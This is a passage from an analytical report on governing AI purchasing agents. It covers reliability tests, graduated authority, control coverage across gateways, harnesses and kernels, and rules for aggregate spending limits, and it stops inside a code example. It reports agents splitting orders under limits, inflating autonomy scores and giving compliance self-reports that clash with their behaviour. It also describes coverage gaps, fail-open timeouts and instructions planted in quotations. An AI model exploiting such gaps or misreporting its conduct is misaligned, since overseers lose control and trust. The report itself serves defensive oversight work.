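| Model | Mean cost | Worst cost | Coefficient of variation |
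|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean. For untrained Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, the standard deviation was $406. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, even though the game was the same each time. A company that tested the agent only once could have seen either result.

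The paper's headline claim is that the best set-up cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams at Georgia Tech. That figure comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which eleven student teams had an average cost of $3,207. A few disastrous games raise that average considerably, and the median team's cost was $1,735. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, a third less than the students' average, but seven of the eleven teams had lower costs. Qwen-3 4B averaged $728, which was lower than all but one team's cost.

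Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well at the game as students, so the small number of teams is a bigger weakness than the use of students.

Steady results aren't enough either. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had the lowest coefficient of variation of the untrained models in the 20-week game, only 13%, but its results were very poor, averaging $7,093.

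### Agent bullwhip

Managers have long known that swings in orders tend to grow as they pass up a supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. A shop that sells a few extra cases orders a few more to be safe, the wholesaler adds its own margin, and the factory receives a surge in orders. Long and colleagues describe a related problem, agent bullwhip, that appears only when the same agents play the same game many times. Their orders in a given week differ from run to run, and these differences grow upstream or over time.

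Let *q*(*k*, *t*) be the order that role *k* places in week *t*, counting the retailer as role 1, and let Var be the variance across repeated runs. The amplification from one role to the next is

*Ψ*(*k*, *t*) = Var[*q*(*k*, *t*)] / Var[*q*(*k* − 1, *t*)].

A value above 1 means the role's orders vary more between runs than those of the role below it. The researchers measure growth over time by dividing a role's variance in one week by its variance the week before.

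Suppose four runs of the game produce these orders in week 15:

| Role | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variance | *Ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 9 |

All three roles order eight cases on average, but the variance of the distributor's orders is 36 times that of the retailer's. A report of average orders would not show this difference.

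The real runs with Qwen-3 4B followed this pattern. In week 15 the retailer's orders barely varied, but the spread widened with each step up the chain. The distributor's orders also became more scattered over the weeks. The agents did not become more consistent with practice, even though they could see what their decisions cost.

The researchers held customer demand at four cases a week throughout to rule it out as a cause of variation in orders. The orders still varied, so the agents' own decisions must have been responsible.

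A simplified model of the chain shows how small errors can grow. Each role orders enough to bring its stock and outstanding orders up to *θ* times its weekly forecast, plus a random error with variance *σ*². The forecast gives a weight of *λ* to the latest order from below. Long and colleagues prove that the variance that these errors cause in role *k*'s orders is at least

2*σ*²(1 + *Γ* + *Γ*² + … + *Γ*ᵏ⁻¹), where *Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*).

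With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.1, *Γ* is about 1.69. The retailer's variance is 2*σ*² and the factory's is at least 20.9*σ*², more than ten times as much, even though every role makes errors of the same size. The model allows negative orders, which the game doesn't, and the researchers don't claim that language models follow this formula. But the model does explain why an error rate that looks harmless in one agent can cause trouble in a chain of four.

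### Why voting did not steady the orders

A common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 samples per order and then with 100, but the orders still varied substantially from run to run, and some were extreme. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

Voting works when most samples agree on a sound answer and a few are wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that these models have no sound ordering method to agree on, since they overreact to backlogs and overlook beer in transit. That can't fully explain the inconsistency, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would be consistent. Some randomness must remain after the vote. Suppose that after a shortage, 52 of 100 samples order 20 cases and the other 48 order eight. A fresh set of samples could easily produce the opposite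 majority. The two games would then have different stock levels and backlogs, so every later decision would start from different conditions.

### Training on the game

Training changed the model's ordering method itself. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts with one another. The model plays a group of games. In the version that worked best, each decision earns a reward *r* equal to minus the costs that the role runs up from that week to the end of the game. The software then scores the decision against the same role's decisions in the same week of the other games:

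advantage = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

If the wholesaler's week-six orders led to later costs of $100, $200 and $300 in three games, their advantages would be about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes orders like the first more likely and orders like the third less likely.

The practice games used random demand, so the model couldn't memorise the pattern in the test. Even so, the mean cost fell from $1,585 to $952. The worst of 30 games cost $1,353, less than the untrained model's average and less than any of the six student teams in the 25-week comparison spent. No agent ordered more than 100 cases in any week.

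The researchers trained one model on the experience of all four roles, then gave each role a copy that saw only local information. When they instead trained a separate model for each role, using only that role's costs, orders stayed erratic and total costs were higher than with no training. The paper attributes the difference to information about costs across the whole chain. However, its best results came from rewarding each role for its own costs, so pooling the four roles' experience may have mattered more than a shared measure of cost.

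This limits who can use the method. A retailer that owns its warehouses and factory could train one model on all of them. The pump manufacturer has no access to its foundry's costs, and the study offers little reason to expect that training an agent on the manufacturer's own records would help. A company also cannot retrain a model in this way if the provider keeps the model's parameters private.

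### Could a spending cap do the same job?

Controls can sometimes rescue an unreliable agent, and the best evidence comes from the Beer Game study itself. The researchers gave each agent a fixed budget and rejected any order that exceeded it, much as a checker enforces the pump manufacturer's limit. This stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing huge orders. In the 20-week game, the cap cut mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B.

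The cap also reduced Llama 4 Maverick's coefficient of variation from 46% to 37%. The paper's table for the 25-week game lists the model's starting figure as 52%, probably because the games differ in length.

In a later test over 25 weeks, the researchers limited total spending to twice total customer demand. This time the cap cut untrained Qwen-3 4B's mean cost by 22%, its worst cost by 45% and its coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%. The cap may have helped more because agents have more time to go wrong in a longer game. The two tests may also have used different models, since the appendix labels the 20-week results "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct".

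A cap without training therefore made the agent's costs about as steady, relative to their average, as training did. The capped, untrained agent's average cost was still around $1,240, 30% more than the trained model's. Adding a cap to the trained model improved it only slightly further.

Supporters of testing can reply that the researchers knew exactly how much beer customers would buy and set the cap accordingly. A real company doesn't know next year's demand. A cap set too high stops very little, and one set too low keeps the agent from responding to a real surge. Still, a company doesn't need a perfect forecast to rule out an order for ten times its annual use. A cap therefore seems worth having whether or not the agent has passed its tests, and the tests show how much the company will have to rely on it.

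### From the game to a purchasing department

The models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably achieve lower costs. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% in the 20-week game. It is less clear that newer models will be more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. Larger models were generally safer and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but were often less consistent from one attempt to the next.

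Other evidence is more favourable to agents. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of language-model agents produced the ordinary bullwhip effect in a simulated supply chain, but their orders varied much less than those of people in earlier experiments. This is compatible with agent bullwhip, because an agent can order more steadily than a person and still not be steady enough for a company to leave it unsupervised.

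The Beer Game also omits much of what makes purchasing difficult, such as false invoices, contractual minimum orders and port closures. Each player has one product, one supplier and a stock figure that is always right. An agent could play the game very well and still read "60" as 60 single seals. If it made that mistake every time, it would still get full marks on a test of consistency alone.

### Testing in stages

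A company can include such problems in its own tests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in four stages, each exposing the company to more potential harm than the last. They wrote for companies that run several agents together, but the stages also suit a single purchasing agent.

The pump manufacturer would first test the agent in a simulation, where it buys for an imaginary plant and the company repeats each scenario many times. The agent would then move to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the ERP system that has realistic records but cannot send orders to suppliers. Next, in a pilot, it would buy a few real parts under a low limit while a buyer watches closely. It would go into full use, with monitoring, only after the pilot. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the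 company should find out why before it continues.

Agents tend to fail less often in simulation than in real work, because simulations leave out many of the complications. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the agent places two bad orders per 1,000 in simulation and the company chooses a factor of five, it should plan for 10 per 1,000. Nobody has a formula for choosing the factor, which depends on how closely the simulation resembles the plant. Pilots can also understate failures, because a buyer who watches every order may quietly fix problems that will go unnoticed once that buyer returns to other work.

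Rare failures take too long to appear in ordinary tests, so testers should provoke them. They could remove the unit from a stock record, hide an instruction in a quotation, or make the ERP system stop responding halfway through an order. If a stock record shows "60" with no unit, the agent should ask someone what it means. An agent that orders 540 seals without asking isn't ready to be given authority to order them, however well it handles clean records.

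### Graduated authority

A company can give an agent that passes these tests graduated authority. The agent first recommends orders, then places them within limits, and later acts alone on work where it has done well. The Basware executive calls these levels Advisor, Collaborator and Operator. Even an Operator stays within limits that the company has tested, and an agent reaches that level for one process at a time. The pump manufacturer's agent might be an Operator for gaskets, which are cheap and easy to return, and an Advisor for castings, which a foundry makes to order.

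Scrutiny can depend on what a mistake would cost. In SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, Arun Kumar of the technology firm Altimetrik contrasts choosing carton sizes with deciding every day whether to send full or part-filled lorries. A carton that is slightly too big wastes some cardboard, so a team can let the agent choose and correct it later. The lorry decisions affect profit across the whole network, and Kumar wants the head of supply chain to oversee them directly. He would also widen an agent's scope in steps, with a set accuracy threshold at each one. If a model has worked with five variables and can now handle 15, the company should check its results before allowing 30.

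The recommending stage produces good evidence only if the company runs it carefully. If buyers see the agent's suggestion first and approve it out of habit, a 98% approval rate is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The pump manufacturer could have its buyers choose a quantity before they see the agent's suggestion, then compare both quantities with what the plant needed.

A record of good small orders also doesn't justify letting an agent place large ones. An agent may buy $500 of gaskets correctly 1,000 times because the task hardly changes from week to week. The company needs separate evidence that the agent can buy $24,000 of castings.

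### Measuring how independently an agent works

An agent can also become more independent without anyone deciding that it should, for example by asking for advice less often. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It distinguishes authority, what the company permits an agent to decide, from autonomy, how independently the agent makes those decisions in practice.

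Their score uses two rates. The initiative rate, *IR*, is the share of tasks that the agent set for itself, as opposed to tasks that a person gave it. The consultation rate, *CR*, is the share of tasks on which it asked someone for information or approval. The score is

*AS* = *w*₁ × *IR* + *w*₂ × (1 − *CR*),

where the company chooses weights that add up to 1. If the purchasing agent handles 20 tasks, sets 15 of them itself and consults a buyer on four, then *IR* is 0.75 and *CR* is 0.2. With equal weights the score is 0.775.

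Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in 240 runs of a ten-week Beer Game. They used five sets of instructions, from one that left the user in charge of every decision to one that let the user only watch. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, and most were near the top of that range.

More autonomy did not consistently go with better results. An autonomy score 0.1 higher went with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer, and there was no clear link between autonomy and cost for the factory or wholesaler. The paper suggests giving agents more freedom at the upstream end of a chain, but two clear results out of four in a noisy simulation are weak evidence for that. The simulated user also approved every request, so the experiment couldn't show whether advice from a competent person would have helped.

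The agents weren't very good at the game, either. Those playing the retailer met only 29% of demand on average, partly because deliveries took at least four weeks. The researchers say the score measures independence, not the quality of decisions. It is useful for noticing change. If an agent's score on castings climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 over a summer and nobody has given it more authority, someone should find out why it is acting more independently.

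However, the score depends on what counts as a task. Suppose the agent splits the same 20 tasks into 40, sets 35 of them itself and still consults a buyer on four. Its score rises from 0.775 to about 0.89, although it has no more freedom than before. A company should keep its definition of a task fixed, or the score will change when the agent merely divides its work differently.

### Evidence for raising or lowering authority

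The Basware executive would judge an agent by its accuracy and how much of its work people have to redo. A fuller list for the pump manufacturer could look like this.

| What the company checks | Reason to raise authority | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity ordered against later need | As close as experienced buyers, or closer | Surpluses or shortages increase |
| The same case, repeated 30 times | Nearly identical orders | Widely different orders |
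| Worst results as well as the average | The company could absorb the worst one | One result would stop the assembly line |
| Rework, such as returns, corrections and disputes | Stable or falling | Rising, even if orders go out faster |
| Deliberately bad records and planted instructions | The agent stops and asks | The agent carries on |

Raising an agent's authority should take much more evidence than lowering it. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent trials, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. To show that fewer than one order in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 clean trials, which would take more than seven months at 5,000 orders a year. A single order may be enough to justify lowering authority if it reveals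 a fault that could recur.

Running the agent on old cases is quicker. The agent could work through 3,000 past decisions in the sandbox within days, and the company already knows how much stock the plant went on to use. The trials wouldn't be fully independent, since an agent that misread one unit of measure could get every order for seals wrong. Old cases also can't show how a supplier would have responded to a different order.

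### When the model or the conditions change

The most serious objection to this approach is that the agent may have changed since it built its track record, because the provider updated the model, someone rewrote the instructions, or the software vendor added a tool. Reid and colleagues say that even a change of wording or a new tool means the company is in effect testing a different agent.

The Beer Game study, for example, changed the agents' stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper's text calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but its appendix shows costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen-3 4B.

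Changing the model can have effects that are just as hard to foresee. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026) reports 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields, in which agents were moved between three open models while keeping the same memory and rules. Some of the model changes, but not all, altered the agents' behaviour significantly. Every model's self-reports indicated full compliance with the policy, regardless of how it then behaved under pressure, so asking a new model whether it understands the purchasing rules is no substitute for observing how it places orders.

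An update can also improve average performance and still break particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this across several updates and six benchmarks, and no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would fail. The pump manufacturer should keep the cases that matter most to it and rerun all of them after an update, even if the provider reports higher scores. If the agent keeps notes from earlier work, the new model will have to read them too, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing it on those notes before switching.

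An agent can get worse even when its model stays the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents while the outside tools they relied on changed. Adding tools, merging them or rewriting their descriptions mostly lowered the agents' scores. The models could still call tools correctly, but the changes disrupted routines that had worked, and the agents made many errors while finding new routines.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest answer, which is to suspend an agent as soon as its model changes and reinstate it only after it passes a new round of tests. Nobody may waive the rule for the most important agents. This is safe, but a plant still has to order seals while the tests run. Having the agent go back to recommending orders would protect the company nearly as well, if there are enough buyers to place them. Kumar suggests running a second model, perhaps the previous version,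 on the same data and alerting someone when the two disagree by more than a set amount. Using the previous version works only while the provider keeps it available.

The objection is therefore strongest against companies that test an agent once and then leave it alone. If an update arrives every three months and each round of live trials takes seven months, the agent will never finish its probation. Such a company has to test the agent mostly on old cases and keep its limits low enough that the company could tolerate the mistakes those tests miss.

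No set of past cases covers everything that might happen next. If the manufacturer has tested its agent with delivery times of two to eight weeks and a port closure pushes them to 14, the agent's good record is no longer much evidence of how well it will handle the next order. The manufacturer can record the range of prices, quantities and delivery times in its tests, and send any order outside that range to a buyer.

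## Do the tools check every action an agent takes?

The pump manufacturer's software can send an unusual order to a buyer only if it receives the order before the supplier does. Enforcing the $25,000 limit and sending alerts about large purchases depend on the same condition. Rules and monitoring work only on actions that pass through a point where software can examine them, and coverage is the share of an agent's actions that do.

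Poor coverage weakens even an excellent control. If *c* is the coverage, and *d* is the share of harmful actions that the control catches among those it examines, then

share of all harmful actions caught = *c* × *d*,

provided that harmful actions are as likely as harmless ones to reach the control. A control that catches 95% of the harmful actions it examines, but examines only 60% of actions, catches 57% overall. A vendor that tests its product by feeding it sample orders measures only *d*, and can honestly advertise 95%. The customer may never notice the difference, because an action that doesn't reach the control leaves no entry in its log.

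### Gateway, harness and operating system

A company can put a control in three main places: a gateway between the agent and the business systems, the harness, or the operating system. An operating-system control works in the kernel, the core of the system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

Suppose the agent orders 775 seals at $40 each. The three controls would have very different information about the order.

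| Placement | What the control can see |
|---|---|
| Gateway | A request to create a purchase order, with the supplier, part, quantity and price |
| Harness | The same request, plus the agent's task and what it read beforehand |
| Operating system | A program on the agent's server connected to the ERP server and sent a short message |

The gateway can apply the $25,000 limit because it has the quantity and can look up the price. The harness check could also detect that the agent relied on a stock figure with no unit. The operating-system control can do neither, because sensible and foolish orders look the same at that level. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine, so someone has to match its records with the harness's to find the order.

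The operating system can check actions that a gateway would miss. If an agent runs a program that opens the company's supplier price list, the kernel handles that request even though no purchase order reaches the gateway. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules must be enforced in the kernel because checks on tool calls miss actions that don't go through a tool. It also notes that ordinary operating-system restrictions return obscure errors that confuse the agent. Its software therefore lets the agent declare policies suited to its task, enforces them in the kernel and explains refusals in terms the agent can use. A misled agent might declare the wrong policies, so a company would still want a person to set the spending limits.

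*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controls on agents, treats the kernel as a backstop. A kernel control can block a forbidden network address or protect a file, but it can't detect when an email breaks a confidentiality agreement because of something the agent read ten minutes earlier. The specification therefore bars vendors from claiming compliance for a product that works only in the kernel.

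### The guardscope study

Until recently, the argument about placement rested mostly on reasoning of this kind. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured what several controls examined and compared the results with an independent record from the kernel.

They began with a design analysis. They listed 15 classes of action, distinguished by the route an action takes from the agent to its effect, and worked out which classes a control in each position could examine.

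| Position of the control | Classes it can check, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Basic gateway | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries traffic to local tools | 3 |
| Harness permissions | 5 |
| Operating system | 13 |

The counts leave out classes where the answer depends on how a company has connected its systems. Gateways and harness checks miss five of the 15 classes, however a company arranges them. A company that buys a second gateway product as a backup may therefore learn more about the actions it already checks without checking any others.

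A basic gateway that checks only one class of action in 15 might still cover all of an agent's buying, if the agent can only call a few ERP functions through that gateway. An agent that can also run programs and write files takes many more classes of action. The easiest way for the pump manufacturer to improve coverage may therefore be to remove abilities that its purchasing agent doesn't need.

The researchers then tested working controls by connecting each one to a real harness and running the same 15 individual actions, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Before each run, they tried an action that the policy was supposed to forbid, and continued only if the control blocked it and logged the block. Without this check, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing anything would have appeared to have poor coverage.

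ActPlane, the tool used for the operating-system position, evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and blocking one. The other eight took effect without evaluation. This result isn't directly comparable with the 13 in the table, which counts classes rather than individual actions, but it shows that an actual product can check far less than its position allows. A kernel control examines an event only if its developers have written a hook, a piece of code that runs when that event occurs.

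A harness check combined with a gateway also evaluated seven actions and missed eight. The researchers didn't test this combination together with ActPlane, but in their results the two sets of seven don't overlap. All three controls together should therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which is good evidence for the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers.

The gateway results were the same with two different harnesses, so they probably reflect the gateway's position more than either harness's design. The kernel control, ActPlane, was more fragile and loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. A company that depends on such a control should confirm after every system update that it still runs.

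The study's 15 actions came from only four of the 15 classes, so most of the table rests on analysis alone. The researchers compiled the list of classes with help from AI models, and nobody has shown that it is complete. Replaying fixed actions without a language model made the runs repeatable, but the results do not show how often a working agent would use each class. None of the tests involved an ERP system.

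An action can be checked and still be judged wrongly. If a mistyped limit lets the order for 775 seals through, guardscope still counts the order as checked. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the controls against attacks.

### Products on sale

The online directory *Agent runtime security & posture* (Agent Security Index, 2026) listed 24 products in late November 2026. The table below lists a few of them alongside the controls from the guardscope tests.

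| Placement | Product | Evidence about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | guardscope runs |
| Gateway | agentgateway | guardscope run |
| Gateway | APERION Smartflow | Vendor's description |
| Gateway | Obsidian's MCP Security Proxy | Vendor's description |
| Beside the harness | HOL Guard | Vendor's description |
| Operating system | ActPlane | guardscope run |
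| Operating system | NVIDIA OpenShell | Vendor's description |
| Operating system and harness | Sysdig AI Defense | Vendor's description |

Toyoda and colleagues classified several dozen systems, mostly from their documentation, and found that gateways were the largest group. Vendors may prefer gateways because they are easier to install than kernel controls, which have to run on the same machine as the agent. A gateway also produces records that a purchasing manager can read.

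Many of these products are for programmers. HOL Guard pauses risky actions by coding agents on a developer's own computer, and OpenShell runs coding agents in isolated environments. They may not work with the harness that a manufacturer's ERP vendor supplies.

According to the directory, Smartflow enforces policy on "every prompt, response and MCP tool call" (MCP is the Model Context Protocol), but this can be true only of the traffic that a customer routes through it. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig criticises tools that monitor only the network for missing many actions that never use it. The guardscope results support this criticism, but they don't show that Sysdig's own product does better, since the researchers didn't test it.

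The directory checks its entries against vendors' websites, published code or other public sources, and marks its own laboratory tests as "pending". An entry can therefore show that a vendor offers a feature, but not that the feature works. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes similar difficulties with a ranking by the security firm Adversa, which found that vendors often claim controls but publish weak technical evidence for them. Adversa deliberately relies on public evidence, so a vendor with good confidential test results could still score badly.

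Some published comparisons are not clearly independent. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four products, including ones from AWS and Microsoft, and ranked DKnownAI Guard first because it detected 96.5% of the risky cases. The researchers all work for one Beijing company, Caizhi Tech, and a buyer should ask what connection that company has with DKnownAI Guard. The score measures how well the product judges the text it receives, so it would be the same even if half of an agent's actions never reached the product.

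### Plans for independent tests

Two organisations have proposed better tests. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and test laboratories, published a first draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* in June 2026. Under the draft, testers would first run each attack with the product switched off. If the attack fails anyway, or the model itself refuses the harmful request, the product would get no credit for stopping it.

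This would prevent the common mistake of crediting a security product with protection that came from the model. If testers hid an instruction to change a supplier's bank details in ten quotations, and the model didn't follow it in eight, they might carelessly report that the security product stopped at least 80% of attacks. That protection could disappear after the provider replaced the model, even though the security product hadn't changed.

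Under the draft, testers should also record the product's version, settings and position, and rely more on evidence they can observe than on what the vendor tells them. They should repeat the runs and report the whole range of results.

The draft usefully corrects guardscope's way of counting by giving a product credit for preventing harm at any stage, even if it missed the earlier ones. A gateway that never examines the supplier's PDF but blocks the change of bank details has protected the company, so a low count of checked actions doesn't always mean poor protection. But the gateway gets that credit only if the change passes through it, and testers who choose only attacks that reach the gateway won't find out whether other attacks bypass it.

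NSS Labs, a testing company, has published a method for evaluating products that work outside the model to protect business AI systems. Its announcement says that vendors won't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product for the test. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that AWS, Microsoft and the security vendor F5 supported an earlier NSS Labs paper on the subject. Vendor support doesn't invalidate a test, but the laboratory should disclose who pays for each test and publish poor results along with good ones.

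### Agents in a vendor's cloud

A company can install a control only where it has access. *AARM* sets out the options according to what the company controls.

| What the company controls | Where it can put a check |
|---|---|
| The agent's machine, code and network | Gateway, harness or operating system |
| The code, but not the machine | Gateway or harness |
| Only the network | Gateway |
| None of these | Only where the vendor provides a connection |

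The last row applies to many agents that companies rent as an online service. The customer can't install a kernel sensor on the vendor's servers, so it needs the vendor to pause each action and request a decision from the customer's software. *AARM* compares this arrangement to how companies apply their security settings to employees' phones through features Apple and Google provide.

Microsoft offers such a connection in Copilot Studio, its service for building agents. Microsoft (2026) claims that its security product, Defender, examines every tool call there before the call runs. Products from other companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity, can use the same connection. But according to Microsoft's documentation, which described the feature as a preview, Copilot Studio skips the outside check for "classic" agents, an older type that follows fixed conversation flows.

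If the security product doesn't respond within one second, Copilot Studio lets the action proceed by default, though an administrator can set it to block the action instead. One second is also too short for a person to review the action, such as a purchasing manager checking a $31,000 order.

According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, Microsoft sends the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the results of earlier tool calls, but CrowdStrike's product analyses only the name of the tool and the details of the request. It could therefore analyse the order for 775 seals, but not the stock record behind it. Zenity receives much the same data and claims to analyse the wider context. Two products can therefore cover the same actions but base their decisions on very different information.

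The connection also supports only two responses, allow or block. If the manufacturer sets CrowdStrike's product to remove a rival's confidential price from an email, the product reports the price but lets the email go out unchanged, so the manufacturer would have to block the whole email. The connection can't hold large orders for approval either, so the ERP system would have to do that.

Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* includes a test message that should always be blocked. Sending it after each update is a sensible precaution, but a block shows only that the two systems are connected. It doesn't show that every kind of action goes through that connection, or that the product would detect a bad order.

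### Agents and older ERP systems

A manufacturer that runs an old ERP system on its own servers has more control, but the system may have no connection designed for agents. If the agent runs on another machine, a kernel sensor on the ERP server would be of limited help, because it would record the agent's requests but not the programs the agent ran or the files it opened.

SAP now sells a gateway for companies that still run ECC, its older ERP system. According to SAP (2026), the MCP Gateway can turn ECC functions into tools for agents, so a customer doesn't have to replace the ERP system first. Each agent gets its own credentials, and the gateway logs the agent's calls and can limit their number.

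*SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), the SAP user group ASUG's account of a June webinar, describes a demonstration in which an agent reviewed a purchase order through the gateway and found that the supplier was inactive. About 20 customers had tried an early version, but none had yet gone live with the general release. The demonstration shows that the gateway can connect an agent to purchasing data, but it provides little evidence about how many of an agent's actions the gateway would check in a working purchasing department.

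SAP's policy of April 2026 also allows autonomous agents to connect only through designs that SAP endorses. Techzine (2026) reported that outside agents would have to work through SAP's own agent, Joule, whereas Salesforce lets them act on its systems directly. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged heads of IT to resist. SAP replies that customers may use any AI platform that connects in an approved way. By July, according to ASUG, SAP had added an option to use other vendors' gateways at the customer's own risk. SAP's preferred link between its agents and outside ones was still incomplete that month, according to its architecture guide.

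SAP has a commercial interest in owning the route agents take, but a single route would make coverage much easier to establish. The policy alone doesn't force agents onto one route, because it is a set of terms and SAP says it will talk to customers before restricting them. A manufacturer that wants all its agents to use the gateway has to enforce that through the accounts and permissions it gives them.

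The ERP system itself may be the best place to check purchase orders. Every order ends up there, so an approval limit on the agent's ERP account applies even to orders that a gateway missed. *AARM* recommends such checks when an agent's vendor offers no connection. These checks have access to the order's full details, but not the agent's reasons. They can't protect the rival's price, because an email to a supplier doesn't pass through the ERP system.

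### What would settle the question

Testers could apply Guardscope's method to purchasing. They would need a sandbox copy of a widely used ERP system, a working agent, and a list of the actions that matter, such as creating an order, changing a supplier's bank details, releasing a payment and emailing a supplier. They would have the agent attempt each action many times, with its model running, and compare the control's log with what the ERP system, mail server and kernel recorded.

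For each type of action, the published result would give the share of attempts that the control checked, the share that something else blocked, and the share that took effect unchecked. A single average would hide which types of action the control missed. A control that checked 99% of all actions but no changes to bank details would be worse for the manufacturer than one that checked 70% and missed only stock lookups.

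The testers should publish these totals with the version of every component. They should report the details of any gap privately to the vendor first, so the vendor can fix it. ERP vendors could pay for the tests, but user groups may be better placed to run them because their members have the systems and no product to sell.

As with tests of the agent itself, one round wouldn't be enough, because a new tool may connect to the ERP system in a different way. The testers should repeat the whole set after each update to the agent, the ERP system, the operating system or the control. Toyoda and colleagues record the exact version of every component in their runs, so that anyone can change one component, repeat a test and see whether the coverage changes.

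## Can controls catch harm built from permitted steps?

A control that examines every order can still miss harm that builds up over several of them. Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent places a $24,000 order for castings with the same foundry on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Each order is below the $25,000 limit, but the third brings the total to $72,000, above the agent's $60,000 weekly limit for one supplier. The checker should hold Friday's order, but if it looks at one order at a time, it would treat that order the same as Monday's because their details are the same.

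### What the checker has to remember

The checker needs a list of recent orders, with the supplier, order number, amount, time and status of each. When Friday's request arrives, it adds the new amount to the orders already on the list:

$24,000 + $24,000 + $24,000 = $72,000 > $60,000.

Whether a weekly limit catches split orders depends on how the company defines a week. When the agent bought four lots of castings, two on a Thursday and two on the following Monday, it stayed within the limit because the count restarted on Monday. A limit on any seven consecutive days would have held the third lot. Orders waiting for approval should count towards the total, since otherwise the agent could spend the same allowance again before the manager decides. Cancelled orders should be subtracted from the total. If the ERP system lists the foundry under two supplier numbers, the checker has to combine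 the orders from both.

This is harder to catch if a maintenance agent also buys from the foundry and each agent keeps its own total. The purchasing agent can spend $48,000 and the maintenance agent $24,000, so neither reaches $60,000 even though the company owes $72,000.

Sharing one total solves this only if the checker reads and updates it in a single step. Suppose the foundry's total is $24,000 and both agents ask to spend another $24,000 at the same time. If the checker reads the total for both requests before updating it, it calculates $48,000 twice and allows both orders. It should reserve the first amount while checking it, so that the second check starts from $48,000. The ERP system is a sensible place to keep the total because it receives both agents' orders.

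### Rules about the past

A checker needs a history of actions to track spending totals and to enforce a sequence, such as phoning a supplier before paying into its new bank account. Separation of duties also requires a record of who requested the change of account, so that the checker can block the same person from approving it.

A restriction may also have to follow data from its source. A rival's confidential price is still confidential after the agent has copied it into a comparison, summarised the comparison and used the summary to draft an email. The email might not show where the price came from, so a rule that checks only the email could miss the disclosure.

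A programmer could write any of these checks in ordinary code, but supporters of formal languages argue that separate, precisely defined rules are easier to read, reuse and analyse than code scattered through each application. Two such languages suit different parts of the problem.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about when things happened. It adds terms such as "once", meaning at some time in the past, to ordinary logic, and some versions let the author attach a time limit. MonPoly is a program that checks such rules against a stream of events. In its notation, with time measured in hours, the weekly limit could be:

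```
(total <- SUM amount; supplier
    (ONCE[0,168] order(supplier, number, amount)))
AND total > 60000
```

The middle line finds every order from the past 168 hours, the first line adds up the amounts for each supplier, and the last line reports a violation if a total is above $60,000. The harness would submit the proposed order to MonPoly before sending it to the foundry.

The rule needs the order number because, without it, MonPoly would treat three $24,000 orders to the same foundry as one repeated fact and count the amount once. Testing the rule with three orders of different sizes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

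Datalog is a database language that derives new facts from recorded ones by means of if-then rules. It is good at following chains. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
carries(E, S) :- quotation(E, S).
carries(E, S) :- depends_on(E, F), carries(F, S).
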